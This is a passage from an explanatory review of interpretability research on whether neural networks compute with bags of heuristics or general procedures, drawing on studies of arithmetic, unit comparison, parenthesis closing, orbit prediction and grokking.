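In close comparisons, knowing which side has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit is much more useful than knowing the exact margin between the quantities. But the contrast between 0.022 and 0.763 exaggerates the case for heuristics, because the exact margin hardly varies among close comparisons and so can't explain much of the variation there. The cues may also do well partly because of pairs with the same unit, such as 1.1 m and 1.2 m, if the data for this analysis included them. In these pairs, the larger numeral always gives the right answer. If the model is confident about them and unsure about pairs with different units, the two cues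 will capture that difference, even though the model makes no mistakes on the same-unit pairs.

That pattern would still be evidence against conversion to a common scale. A model that first converted both lengths to metres should compare 1.1 m with 1.2 m about as well as it compares 110 cm with 1.2 m.

Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations using distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the residual stream carry a chosen variable. They searched for one set of directions for the numeral difference and another for the unit difference, then replaced the activations along both sets with those from other prompts. For example, the numeral difference in "500 cm or 2 cm" is 2.4, and the unit difference in "3 m or 7 km" is −3. Inserting both into a third prompt gives a sum of −0.6, which predicts that the model will choose the second quantity.

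Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer in 88% to 96% of these tests, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% for guessing. Directions for the two lengths on a common scale predicted its answers less well at every layer the researchers reported. This is good evidence that the model represents the numeral difference and the unit difference separately, but it isn't evidence that the model combines them only roughly, because the researchers calculated the predicted answers by adding the two full differences, which is the exact rule. The evidence for rough cues comes from the surrogate models. Sasaki and colleagues accept that neither method uniquely identifies the mechanism.

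All these models had to answer immediately. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, often converts the units explicitly. To compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and then chose the second. When it compared 53.358 cm with 0.047 mm, its reasoning also described the second length as tiny. So a language model may follow the standard procedure when it writes out its reasoning, even if a closely related model relies on cues when it has to answer immediately.

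### Sound and faulty mechanisms for closing parentheses

A model can also give the wrong answer even when it contains a part that is nearly always right. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to complete lines of code such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing parentheses. Each model has a separate token for each number of closing parentheses from one to four, so it has to choose the right number in one step. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two. Most had low accuracy when it was three or four, and the four GPT-2 models were always wrong when it was four.

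The researchers calculated how much each attention head and neuron contributed to the logits of these four tokens, and checked whether it raised the right one most. They counted a component as part of a sound mechanism if it did so at least 70% of the time for more than one of the four answers. Such components were rare. Of the 1,024 attention heads in CodeLlama-7b, a model trained on code, 27 reached 70% for one answer, six for two and only one for all four. That head was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. CodeLlama-7b therefore sometimes gives a wrong answer even when this head raises the right token most.

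Most other components promote right and wrong answers together. One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b usually has a negative activation when the line needs one closing parenthesis and a positive activation when it needs four. The negative activation correctly raises the logit of one parenthesis, but the positive activation raises the logits of both three and four, so the choice between those two depends on other components. The model makes an error when its components together promote a wrong token more than the right one.

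To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on lines that need four parentheses from 0% to about 100%, a much larger improvement than one would expect if the model lacked the information it needed. On HumanEval, a general test of programming ability, strengthening 20 heads changed the scores of CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9B by less than one point and raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6% to 17.1%.

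It is less clear how general the sound mechanisms are. The test prompts for each answer differed only in the number to be printed, which doesn't affect how many parentheses the line needs. Passing for all four answers therefore shows only that a head works on four kinds of line. The head may track open parentheses in any code, or it may respond to how often `str` appears. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data may have exaggerated how well the method works. In Pythia-6.9B, either of two separate sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100%, so the model has more than one useful mechanism for the task.

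They also tried the method on arithmetic, where strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%. In Llama3-8B, accuracy rose from 74% to 80% on multiplication, but only from 82% to 84% on addition, and it hardly changed on subtraction. Either Llama3-8B's mistakes in addition and subtraction have other causes, or this method doesn't find the heads that would correct them.

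To explain arithmetic errors, Nikankin and colleagues measured only how strongly heuristic neurons supported the correct number. In their study of parentheses, Rai and colleagues also measured support for the wrong answers, and found that it can determine which answer the model gives.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for heuristics without examining a network's internals. They trained a network on one task, then studied how it generalised when it learned a related task from a small amount of data. A network that had learned the laws behind the first task should apply them to the second.

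Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity, which also applies to many other problems. The force between a planet and the sun depends on their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

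The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the remaining 99% poorly. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well from the same amount of data.

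Next, the researchers trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. To find the law behind its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran this search on five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Another was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which can vary only between 0.54 and 1. That formula and two others left out distance. When the researchers used predictions from a model that had the true masses and positions, the same search returned Newton's law every time.

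Missing information about mass can't fully explain the network's failure on this test. Newton's law requires a planet's mass, which the network could hardly have worked out from a list of positions, because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit around a much heavier sun. But in the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removed the effect of its mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and the masses affect the paths. The search then returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

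Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, and describe what it has learned as piecemeal heuristics. But five different formulas are weak evidence for five different mechanisms. A search for a formula always returns one, and if no simple formula fits the predictions well, small differences between samples can change which one it returns. A single mechanism that predicts forces badly could produce the same result. The experiment is much better evidence that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without acquiring a law of gravity that it can apply to a new task.

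The researchers ran a similar test on Othello, using networks they had trained themselves. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled lists of moves, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists that lead to the same position. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70. One that had never been trained on the game scored 0.71, so learning Othello had not helped.

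In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues further trained networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often had some discs wrong, but even then they frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal, because their original training required nothing more. This is compatible with the success of the probes on Othello-GPT, since a network's activations may contain most of the board even if further training builds mainly on the parts that matter for legal moves.

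### Is all network computation made of heuristics?

In 2024, an interpretability researcher proposed that heuristics explain everything a neural network does. In this hypothesis, each layer contains many heuristics, which are simple functions such as a logical test, a small calculation or an entry in a lookup table. Later layers use the outputs of earlier heuristics, and complex behaviour arises from how the heuristics combine. He also claimed that people could understand a network by breaking its computation into heuristics, and that several breakdowns could be acceptable as long as each was accurate and comprehensible.

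He distinguished three degrees of success. In the weakest, researchers can explain any single run of the network as a combination of heuristics. In the next, they know all the heuristics the network uses for some task. In the strongest, they know every heuristic in the network and how they fit together.

The hypothesis's author concedes that it is hard to test because enough simple functions can reproduce any computation. A discussion of shift ciphers shows the difficulty. These ciphers move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". GPT-4 decodes a shift of 13 unusually well, probably because that cipher is the most common one online. It also tends to do better on small shifts than on large ones, which some researchers take as a sign of step-by-step reasoning with occasional errors. The author replied that the model might have a heuristic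 that moves a letter by one place and can apply it only a limited number of times. This explanation is hard to distinguish from an algorithm with unreliable steps, but it suggests looking inside the network for separate components that turn *b* into *a*, *c* into *b* and so on.

For this reason, he thinks the claim that people can understand the parts is the more testable half of the hypothesis. One critic objected that this claim doesn't follow from the other half. A computer made of billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is easy to understand.

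The author gave two reasons for optimism. Automated tools can help interpret large numbers of components, and researchers probably wouldn't need to understand very many heuristics at once. He added that a list of heuristics should at least be easier to interpret than the original network. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying people would understand the network.

The second reason depends on how many heuristics contribute to a typical answer and how strongly they interact. The critic therefore suggested adding limits to the definition, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones or to pass on no more than 30 bits of information. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to such limits. The part of the A4 rule in Othello-GPT that checks B4 would probably meet the first limit, since it involves one earlier neuron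 and three attention heads. Subtraction in Llama3-8B seems less likely to meet it, because its circuit contains thousands of neurons.

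## When training produces a general procedure

The small network that adds modulo 113 learned to compute almost all its answers with one short formula, while Othello-GPT and the Llama models seem to contain many separate rules. Training favors any change that improves predictions, whether it adds a narrow rule or part of a general procedure. Researchers have followed small networks through training to learn when it produces a general procedure instead of a collection of narrow rules.

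### Grokking in three phases

Small networks that learn modular arithmetic often answer all their training examples correctly long before they can answer any others. After much more training, their accuracy on unseen examples rises quickly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, it happened after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

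The researchers knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for the same circuit in earlier versions of it. They measured the loss with only those frequencies kept in the logits, which shows how well the general circuit works on its own. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network does with memorised answers alone.

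| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, accuracy hardly changes, but the network relies less and less on memorised answers, even for the training pairs. The general circuit is therefore in place well before accuracy suddenly improves, which happens when the network loses the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

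Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, so that weights fade unless they help to reduce the loss. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and it did not occur without some form of regularisation. When the training set included enough of the possible pairs, the delay disappeared and the network improved on training and unseen pairs at the same time.

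### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why weight decay favours the general circuit. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still reduce the first term, because they make the network more confident, but larger weights increase the second. Suppose that two circuits give the same logits, and that the memorising circuit needs weights with a norm of 30 and the general one a norm of 20. Their penalties are $450\alpha$ and $200\alpha$. Training can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other, even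 though both already give the right answers.

Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two lookup tables whose strengths could change during training. When both tables could grow equally fast, performance on unseen examples improved without a delay. When they made the general table less efficient, that performance never improved.

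In this theory, a memorising circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows, because it has to store every additional training pair, while a general circuit can keep the same weights. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by testing networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, and networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size.

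They therefore predicted that a network could lose a general procedure it had already learned. To test this, they trained networks to perfect accuracy, then continued training on a small subset of the same pairs. Below a critical subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, and the strength of weight decay hardly affected that size. They also predicted that some networks trained near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 did so, including one that reached 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. These results are strong evidence for the theory in this setting, because the researchers predicted both effects before looking for them.

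The theory's implications for language models are less clear. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation assumes there are no circuits between the group that memorises and the group that generalises. Heuristics fall between the two, because they work on unseen numbers but don't determine the whole answer. If a task allows many such heuristics, we should expect performance to improve gradually as the model learns more of them.

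### Newer evidence on size, data and weight decay

A network can learn a general procedure without the delay. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime, and separately measured how quickly each size could memorise random answers. The smaller networks generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise all the training answers, because memorising would have taken them longer than learning to generalise. Larger networks memorised faster, so they did that first.

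The size at which the two times crossed was a good predictor of the size at which grokking began. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the predictions were typically about 48% too large. Song and Ye extrapolated their formulas to predict that no network would consistently grok for primes above about 168. They still found five cases at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

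Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small MLP networks under 384 combinations of settings. Doubling the share of pairs used for training made generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the network's width made it only 1.2 times as fast. Nearly all networks generalised when weight decay was 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that when weight decay is below about 1, the memorised solution is stable and training can't replace it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because training stopped after 150,000 steps and many networks below the supposed boundary did generalise. The results fit equally well with Varma and colleagues' view that weaker weight decay slows the change.

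Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, dispute that weight decay or shrinking weights are essential for generalisation. They trained a network to match the output probabilities of a "teacher", another network that had already generalised on arithmetic modulo 113. The new network's task was arithmetic modulo 107, and its training data included only 20% of the pairs. It generalised without weight decay, even as its weights grew. Without the teacher, it failed to generalise even after 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

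This shows that a network can generalise while its weights grow, but the teacher's probabilities probably contained information about the general solution. In their test with 30% of the pairs and no teacher, networks generalised within 15,000 iterations only when trained with weight decay. Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, and suspect that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient circuits.

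Efficiency explains which circuit the model ends up using, but not how long the change takes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) presents its theory of the delay as complementary to this explanation. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) discusses another possible cause of the delay. Once the training loss is low, the gradients are weak, so the weights move slowly.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the size of the resulting circuit also depends on the learning rule, but varies little between random starting points. The learning rule combines how training calculates each weight's share of the error with how it updates the weights. Researchers could also redistribute the weights of a finished circuit without changing its accuracy on unseen examples. So the number of neurons a task needs is a poor guide to whether they carry out one procedure or many.

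### One adder for direct and indirect inputs

A general procedure is more useful if other parts of the network can supply its inputs. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, given either directly, as in "17 + 19", or through variables, as in "b = 17, b + 19". They removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, the network never saw "c = 1, c + 3" either. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum.

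The network reached 99.4% accuracy on the missing pairs and 99.6% on the new variable positions. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up information about the variable before it, and the equals sign picks up information about the two operands. In the second layer, the equals sign uses this information to find the matching numbers and bring them to the MLP layer, which adds them.

The vector that entered the MLP layer was nearly the same for "b + 19" as for the equivalent sum with plain numbers. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the part that adds and gave it every pair of numbers, it answered 99.94% correctly. Its neurons also followed the wave patterns seen in other networks that add on circles. This is good evidence that the model uses the same mechanism when the form of the question changes.

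The parts became general at different times. The network learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 steps, and soon afterwards learned to look up variables. But until about step 15,000, it failed on sums with one variable in a position missing from training, because the attention layers did not fetch the right number. A network can contain a sound general procedure and still fail on new inputs because another part supplies the wrong values.

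Exoo and colleagues argue mathematically that an adder helps the network learn to look up variables. In a simplified model with the adder already in place, the first training update mainly strengthens the attention pattern that matches each variable with its number. The network also had to see at least a quarter of all number pairs, and about one sum with two variables for every five with none. The detailed analysis covers a single training run on a very simple task, so it shows that reuse can develop but not how common it is in language models.

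A similar adder can develop in a network that produces images. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in steps, to add modulo 23. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given images of W (22) and C (2), the model had to draw B (1), because 24 is 1 modulo 23.

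When each letter had a single image, the network first memorised and then generalised. It represented the numbers with a few frequencies and combined them into the products that the angle-addition identities require. Attention can easily form these products because it multiplies the vectors it moves by its attention weights. In this network, the weights carried waves for one number and the vectors carried waves for the other.

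When trained on 256 different images of each letter, the model first determined which letter to draw and then refined its appearance. When researchers gave it a partly noisy image of the wrong letter, it could correct the letter early in the process but not late. A measure of how strongly its activity concentrated on a few frequencies predicted this turning point well ($R^2$ = 0.84). The general procedure therefore affects the result during only part of the process, so a late test could miss it.

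### How heuristics develop in Pythia-6.9B

Pythia-6.9B shows a different pattern. Its developers published versions saved during training, and Nikankin and colleagues examined one every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. They started at step 23,000 because that version was the first to do arithmetic reasonably well.

They looked for the final model's heuristic neurons in each earlier version, and counted a neuron only if it already had the same label. The number of matches grew gradually during training. They measured how much these shared neurons mattered by comparing the circuit's faithfulness with only the shared neurons to its faithfulness with all the heuristic neurons present in that version. On average, the shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The other heuristic neurons gradually became less important.

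Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism by repeating their prompt-by-prompt ablations at every training stage. The ablations greatly reduced accuracy even in the earliest version of the model, so they conclude that heuristics were the main mechanism throughout. They suggest that the model may settle too firmly on simple strategies it learns early.

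There is good evidence that the heuristics accumulate steadily, but the evidence that no other mechanism came first covers only training after step 23,000. The model had already learned some arithmetic by then, so the test would miss any earlier change. The test also can't rule out a general circuit that grows alongside the heuristics or uses them. The modular addition network contained such a circuit for thousands of epochs before its accuracy improved, and researchers found it because they knew which frequencies to measure. A comparable test in Pythia would track the helix representation across the same checkpoints.

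Training a language model probably also works differently from training the modular addition network. That network saw the same 3,800 or so pairs thousands of times, until weight decay was almost the only pressure left on its weights. A language model sees most passages only a few times, and little of its training text is arithmetic. A rule that roughly predicts the size of an answer improves the model's predictions immediately, and the model still has plenty to learn from other text before its arithmetic is perfect.

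### Carries and the fixed number of layers

Even with ideal training data, a language model that answers immediately has to finish its calculation in a fixed number of layers. This is a problem for carries in addition. The first digit of 49,999 + 50,001 depends on the last digits, because the carry passes through every column. A procedure that handled one column per layer would run out of layers if the numbers were long enough.

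In a faster method, a network can classify all columns at once by the sum of their two digits. If the sum is 8 or less, the column never produces a carry. If it is 10 or more, the column always does. If it is 9, the column produces a carry only if it receives one from the right. The network can then combine neighbouring columns into pairs. If the left column's digits add up to 9, the pair behaves like the right column, and otherwise it behaves like the left one. Combining columns into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, takes five rounds for 32 columns.

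*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a small transformer that uses this three-way classification to add five-digit numbers. The model spreads the work over several token positions, so it computes whether the answer needs a sixth digit before it writes the first one. The circuit is systematic, but its parts are specific to particular columns, and none would handle an additional column.

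In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues studied this kind of saving more generally. An automaton reads symbols one at a time and updates a state chosen from a fixed list, such as the carry in column addition. They proved that a transformer can reproduce any such process with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and that for many automata a fixed number is enough. They call these solutions shortcuts because they take fewer sequential steps. Such shortcuts can be exact, unlike heuristics, which ignore relevant information. But the shortcuts that networks learned in their experiments were often brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

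Some tasks, such as tracking five cups as someone swaps them in pairs, seem to be beyond any transformer with a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such transformer with limited numerical precision can track the cups exactly through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps.

Addition doesn't have this theoretical obstacle, but a network can do well on ordinary examples without learning the full rule. Whether a column produces a carry depends on the columns to its right only when its two digits add up to 9, which happens for 10% of random pairs. A network that uses only the next two columns to the right can therefore determine 99% of carries and guess the rest. The full rule would offer much advantage only if the training data included many examples with long runs of columns that add up to 9.

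### How tokens change the task

The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects which procedure it can learn. If "226" is one token, the model has to learn which digits the token contains from how people use it in text. It can then add two short numbers without passing a carry between tokens. If each digit is a separate token, column addition is easier to express, but the model has to line up the columns and handle the carries.

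Tokens that hold several digits can make longer numbers harder to add. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, it splits 1234 into "123" and "4" but keeps 567 whole. To add them, the model must combine the 4 with the 7 in "567". With 12345, the second token becomes "45", and the digits line up differently again. A rule learned for one length may therefore fail for another, even if the model can add short numbers.

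Tokens can also encourage more regular solutions. Models trained only for addition, for example, developed circular representations when an answer took up several tokens.

### When the steps are in the text

A model that writes out intermediate steps can spread a computation over many passes through its layers, one for each token, and each pass can use what the model has already written. To add two numbers, it can start with the units, write down the digit and the carry, and move on to the next column.

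Each column then requires only adding two digits and a carry, which has 200 possible cases. The model could memorise these cases or combine a few heuristics. The carry and the current position are in the text, and repeating the step produces the correct sum for numbers of any length that fits. The process as a whole is a unified algorithm, even though a researcher examining a single pass might find only heuristics. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 seems to work in a similar way when it converts units in writing.

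This removes the limit on the number of steps, but errors add up. If each column is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the model gets only about 61% of 50-column sums right. At 99.9% per column, it gets about 95% right. The model also has to copy the correct digits and keep its place, so a long calculation can fail even if every one-digit sum is correct.

Written steps don't always show how a model computed its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 only after it had given its answer, so the description could not have contributed to it. Steps written before the answer can contribute, but the model may not use them. Researchers can test whether it does by changing a carry in the text and letting the model continue. If the next digit changes to match, the model is using the written steps.

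## The argument that a bag of heuristics limits what a mechanistic account can predict

Suppose that researchers study a model on a few hundred sums and then want to predict how it will handle others. If the model uses one procedure for every sum, whatever they learned about it should still apply. If it uses thousands of narrow rules, they may have found only the rules that their own sums activated. This contrast is the basis of a sceptical argument about interpretability:

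1. A mechanism found on some inputs supports predictions about new inputs only if it still operates on them.
2. In a bag of heuristics, the set of active rules changes from one input to the next, and so does the sum of their contributions.
3. Researchers compile their list of rules from a sample of inputs, so the list contains no information about rules that no input in the sample activated.
4. The list therefore predicts nothing about new inputs beyond what the model's behaviour on the sample already suggested.

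Step 1 fits a common view of explanation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold that an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, so we can use it to work out what would happen if things were different. If a mechanism has stopped operating, an account of it will give wrong answers about what would happen. However, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that a pattern inside a network may be a trace of the rule the network learned, and may help to predict its behaviour even if the pattern has no causal role. Step 1 therefore covers only predictions based on the mechanism itself.

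Some direct evidence supports step 2. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measured how much each of about 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2b matters for addition. It ranked the connections separately for all 64 combinations of operand lengths from one to eight digits, then compared the rankings. With a rank correlation of 0.6 as the threshold, the combinations formed about five groups, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums in which the first number is longer. Swapping the lengths of the two operands sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the order makes no difference to column addition. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), which studied the same model, describes such changes as transitions between algorithms.

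That description may be too strong. The number of groups depends on the threshold, because at 0.4 all 64 combinations belong to one group, and near 1 each combination forms its own. Different circuits can also carry out the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in their copying experiment. Sun showed that the important connections change with the form of the sum, but not that the model switches to an unrelated method.

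### Three kinds of prediction

Whether step 4 follows depends on what we mean by prediction. In one sense, a bag of heuristics is as predictable as any other network, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on any new input and see the output. But this explains nothing, because it is just another observation of the model's behaviour. A complete list of the model's neurons and connections would be a second copy of the weights, so it would include even the rules that no sampled input activated.

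Deriving the output from a short description is harder. A person can do this for the small network that adds modulo 113, using the formula for its logits to work out its answer to almost any pair of numbers without running it.

A person may also predict where and how a model will fail, without deriving every answer. Someone who knows that GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10 can expect many of its wrong answers to be off by 10. A description of flawless addition can't support this prediction, because it implies that the model makes no mistakes.

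To be useful, an account of the mechanism has to predict better than a guess based on behaviour alone. Someone who has watched a model solve hundreds of sums will expect it to solve the next one, and may also expect it to add larger numbers than they have seen it add.

### Predicting 137 + 248 from sums of smaller numbers

We can compare the two accounts of addition on 137 + 248 = 385. Suppose two teams have studied a model only on numbers below 100. One has found an ideal Clock algorithm, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a line for size. The other has found an ideal bag of heuristics, with rules for the result's digits and its approximate size. The sum 137 + 248 is out of distribution for both explanations, though probably not for the model, whose training text would have contained many larger numbers.

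All four periods divide 100, so 137 has the same angles as 37, and 248 has the same angles as 48. The circles therefore give the same result for 137 + 248 as for 37 + 48, a number that ends in 85.

| Part of the answer | Clock algorithm fitted below 100 | Heuristics found below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit 5 | 252° + 288° gives 180° on the circle of period 10 | Rules for results that end in 5 may still apply |
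| Tens digit 8 | 133.2° + 172.8° gives 306° on the circle of period 100 | Rules for results with 8 as the tens digit may still apply |
| Hundreds digit 3 | Only the line for size could supply it | The list has no range rule for results near 385 |

The circles leave ten candidates between 0 and 999, spaced 100 apart from 85 to 985. If the line continues past 100 at the same rate, it can be used to select 385. It only has to be accurate to within 50, because the nearest other candidates are 285 and 485. But the researchers have no evidence that the line continues. Numbers below 100 cover only a tenth of a circle with a period of 1,000, so that part of the circle would look almost straight, and researchers fitting those numbers could easily mistake it for a line.

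The list of heuristics reaches the same ten candidates if its rules for both digits still apply. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the researchers could not have found a rule for results between 350 and 400. They might conclude that the model has no such rule and will fail. This forecast would usually be wrong for Llama3-8B, which gets nearly all additions of this size right and so would have a rule that the list lacks.

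Neither account can therefore predict the hundreds digit without further evidence, but a person who assumes only that Llama3-8B can add will predict 385. The Clock account needs less evidence, however, because one fact about the line would extend it to all the larger numbers, while the list would need a new rule for every range of results. If the line were noisy, the Clock account would also predict that many wrong answers differ from the right one by a multiple of 100.

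### The break at 100 in GPT-J

The assumption about the line seems to be false in GPT-J. The first principal component of its number representations, the direction along which they vary most, changes almost linearly with the number's size below 100 but shifts sharply at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space and therefore studied only two-digit addition.

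Other parts of the representation may carry over across the break. The analysis that revealed the periods 2, 5 and 10 covered 360 numbers, about 260 of which have three digits. The short periods therefore probably exist on both sides, although the circles could lie along different directions in the residual stream. The break may also be limited to the operands, since a single helix fits results from 0 to 198 well at the equals sign.

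For 137 + 248, this leaves the prediction of the last digit better supported than the prediction of the hundreds digit. The Clock account also may not apply to the answer, 385, because it covers only answers that the model gives in one token. GPT-J has a single token for every number up to 361 but not for every larger number.

Researchers could test how well the helix extends to larger numbers by fitting it to numbers below 100 and inserting its vector for 137 into a prompt with a different first number. If the answer changes as it does with smaller numbers, the fitted helix also works for 137. Any unified algorithm would need a similar test, because its short description applies to a new input only if the model represents that input in the way the description assumes.

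### How far a list of heuristics reaches

Step 3 is correct about rules that are missing from the list, but a rule on the list can cover many inputs that nobody has tested. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron's rule is "the result lies between 150 and 180", which applies to thousands of subtractions. Researchers who have checked the neuron on a few hundred of them could reasonably predict that it will activate on the rest. They would sometimes be wrong, because heuristic neurons can stay inactive on inputs that their labels cover. Nikankin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to most even first operands but not to 226 in "226 - 68 =".

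The changing combinations in step 2 are also less of a problem than they seem. Fifty rules that can each be active or inactive allow about $10^{15}$ combinations, far more than anyone could test. But if the rules don't affect one another, researchers need to know only fifty contributions, and can add up those of the active rules to predict the result for combinations that never occurred in the sample.

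Researchers can't predict a model's output from each rule's separate contribution when some rules change the inputs of others, as the indirect heuristics in Llama3-8B seem to do. Each rule's contribution then depends on which other rules are active, so researchers also have to learn how the rules interact.

Researchers can also use a list of rules to predict systematic errors when two rules give different answers. In comparisons of quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, a rule for choosing the larger numeral conflicts with one for choosing the larger unit. Researchers can identify such pairs from the rules alone, but they also need the strength of each rule to predict which answer the model will give.

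A bag of heuristics may be more informative than a unified algorithm for this kind of prediction, because an exact algorithm has no internal conflicts that could cause errors. But neither team designed its account of addition for this purpose, since both relied mainly on prompts that the models answer correctly.

Predicting failure from the absence of a rule is much harder. Within the range that Nikankin and colleagues studied, missing rules don't seem to be the main cause of Llama3-8B's errors. Outside that range, a rule may be missing from the researchers' list only because of the prompts they chose. To show that the model lacks the rule, researchers would have to search its weights or test it on the new inputs.

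Sun argues that some failures can be predicted without listing the model's algorithms. If a model learns a separate algorithm for each input length, its limited capacity guarantees that it will fail beyond some length. This conclusion is sound if no shared procedure covers the remaining lengths, but it doesn't identify the length at which the model fails. Predicting that length would be more useful, and would still require knowing which algorithms the model has.

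### When a general procedure stops deciding the answer

A unified algorithm doesn't guarantee correct predictions either. Geiger and colleagues define what it means for a network $L$ to implement an algorithm $H$. Researchers need one translation, $\tau$, from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and another, $\omega$, from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm. For every change $i$ in a chosen set, the two must then agree:

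$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

For a network to implement an algorithm, changing the network and translating its output into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. A new input also counts as a change. The claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore covers only a particular set of inputs and interventions.

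We can see how this matters in a small network adapted from one of their examples. It receives two pairs of numbers and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, which they are if both pairs match or neither does. With $d_1$ for the difference within the first pair and $d_2$ for the difference within the second, both taken as positive, it computes

$$y = |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

and answers "alike" if $y$ is 0 or less. When all four numbers are 0 or 1, this gives the right answer in all 16 cases. A researcher could correctly describe the network as checking each pair for a match and then comparing the two results.

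The description fails for larger numbers. Neither (0, 1) nor (0, 200) is a matching pair, so the network should answer "alike". But $y$ is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network answers "not alike". No test with zeros and ones could have revealed this error, but the formula shows that it begins when neither pair matches and the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other.

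A general procedure may also keep working while other components outweigh it or give it the wrong inputs. This happened to the reliable parenthesis head in CodeLlama-7b and, for part of training, to the adder in the transformer that learned to add variables. A researcher who knew only about the head or the adder would have predicted too many correct answers.

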